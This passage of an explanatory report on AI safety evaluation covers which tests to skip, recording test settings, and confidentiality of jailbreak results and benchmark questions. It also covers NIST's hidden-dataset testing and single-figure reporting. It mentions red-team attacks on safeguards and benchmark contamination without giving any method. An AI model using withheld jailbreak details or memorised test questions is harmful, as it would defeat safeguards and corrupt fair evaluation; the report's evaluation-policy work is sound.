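Evaluators can skip some of these tests, because few decisions need every row. An evaluator concerned about misuse can begin with the best harness and the safeguards off. If the system fails even the easiest steps after a serious effort to make it succeed, testing its safeguards on those tasks would reveal very little. A developer that publishes its model's weights can skip the tests of the released product when it estimates the worst case. The shared harness matters mainly to people who want to replace one model with another.

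Recording the settings takes little work compared with running the tests, since evaluation software can log most of them. But people neglect it when they have to fill in another form by hand. Reuel and colleagues point out that such reporting checklists are not widely used, so their system extracts as much as it can from existing records.

### Confidentiality

An evaluator can't safely publish everything. A full account of a successful jailbreak would show others how to repeat it, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends deciding what to disclose according to the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need every detail to fix the fault.

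The public report could give the training, time, budget and success rate of the attacker in the worked example without describing his method. It could also state what the evaluator withheld and who has seen it. Security is rarely a good reason to leave out the margin of error or whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI makes its reporting list subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which is reasonable but broad enough to excuse almost any omission.

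Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answers or unfair scoring. ISED suggests releasing part of a benchmark and withholding the rest. If a model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen those questions. How much to withhold is still disputed, but ISED thinks only withholding a large proportion would greatly reduce this risk.

Another option is for a trusted body to hold the data and run the tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme, begun in July 2026, that scores models on hidden datasets with common measures. Outside experts can contribute datasets, and developers can submit models without seeing the questions. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This is a good way to compare models fairly, as long as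 NIST checks the hidden tasks well, because nobody else can check them.

Keeping a test's method secret is harder to justify than keeping its questions secret. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics. If a company announces that its model did well under such a framework, readers cannot tell what the company is claiming.

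### Readers who want a single number

A busy minister or purchasing manager may reasonably ask for a single figure, but averaging the four rows would not give them a useful one. The average mixes what the systems can do without protection with what the products do in use, and it depends on which rows the evaluator happened to run. Across all four rows, the average is 36% for A and 31% for B, so B looks safer. If the evaluator had run only the shared harness and the plain requests to save money, the averages would be 22% for A and 28% for B, and A would look safer.

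It is better to report the row that bears on the reader's decision, with the test conditions in the same sentence. For someone worried about moderately skilled criminals, that is "12% for B and 30% for A, against one tester with two days". The reader gets a short answer, and a journalist who copies the sentence will include the conditions.

Reuel and colleagues try a similar approach on their website. The default view, meant for readers who aren't researchers, describes in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Where settings are missing, readers see a note that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. Researchers can switch to a view of the same record that lists each missing setting. The team gives no overall grade. People they interviewed liked the system, but the team has not yet systematically tested whether it helps readers draw better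 conclusions.
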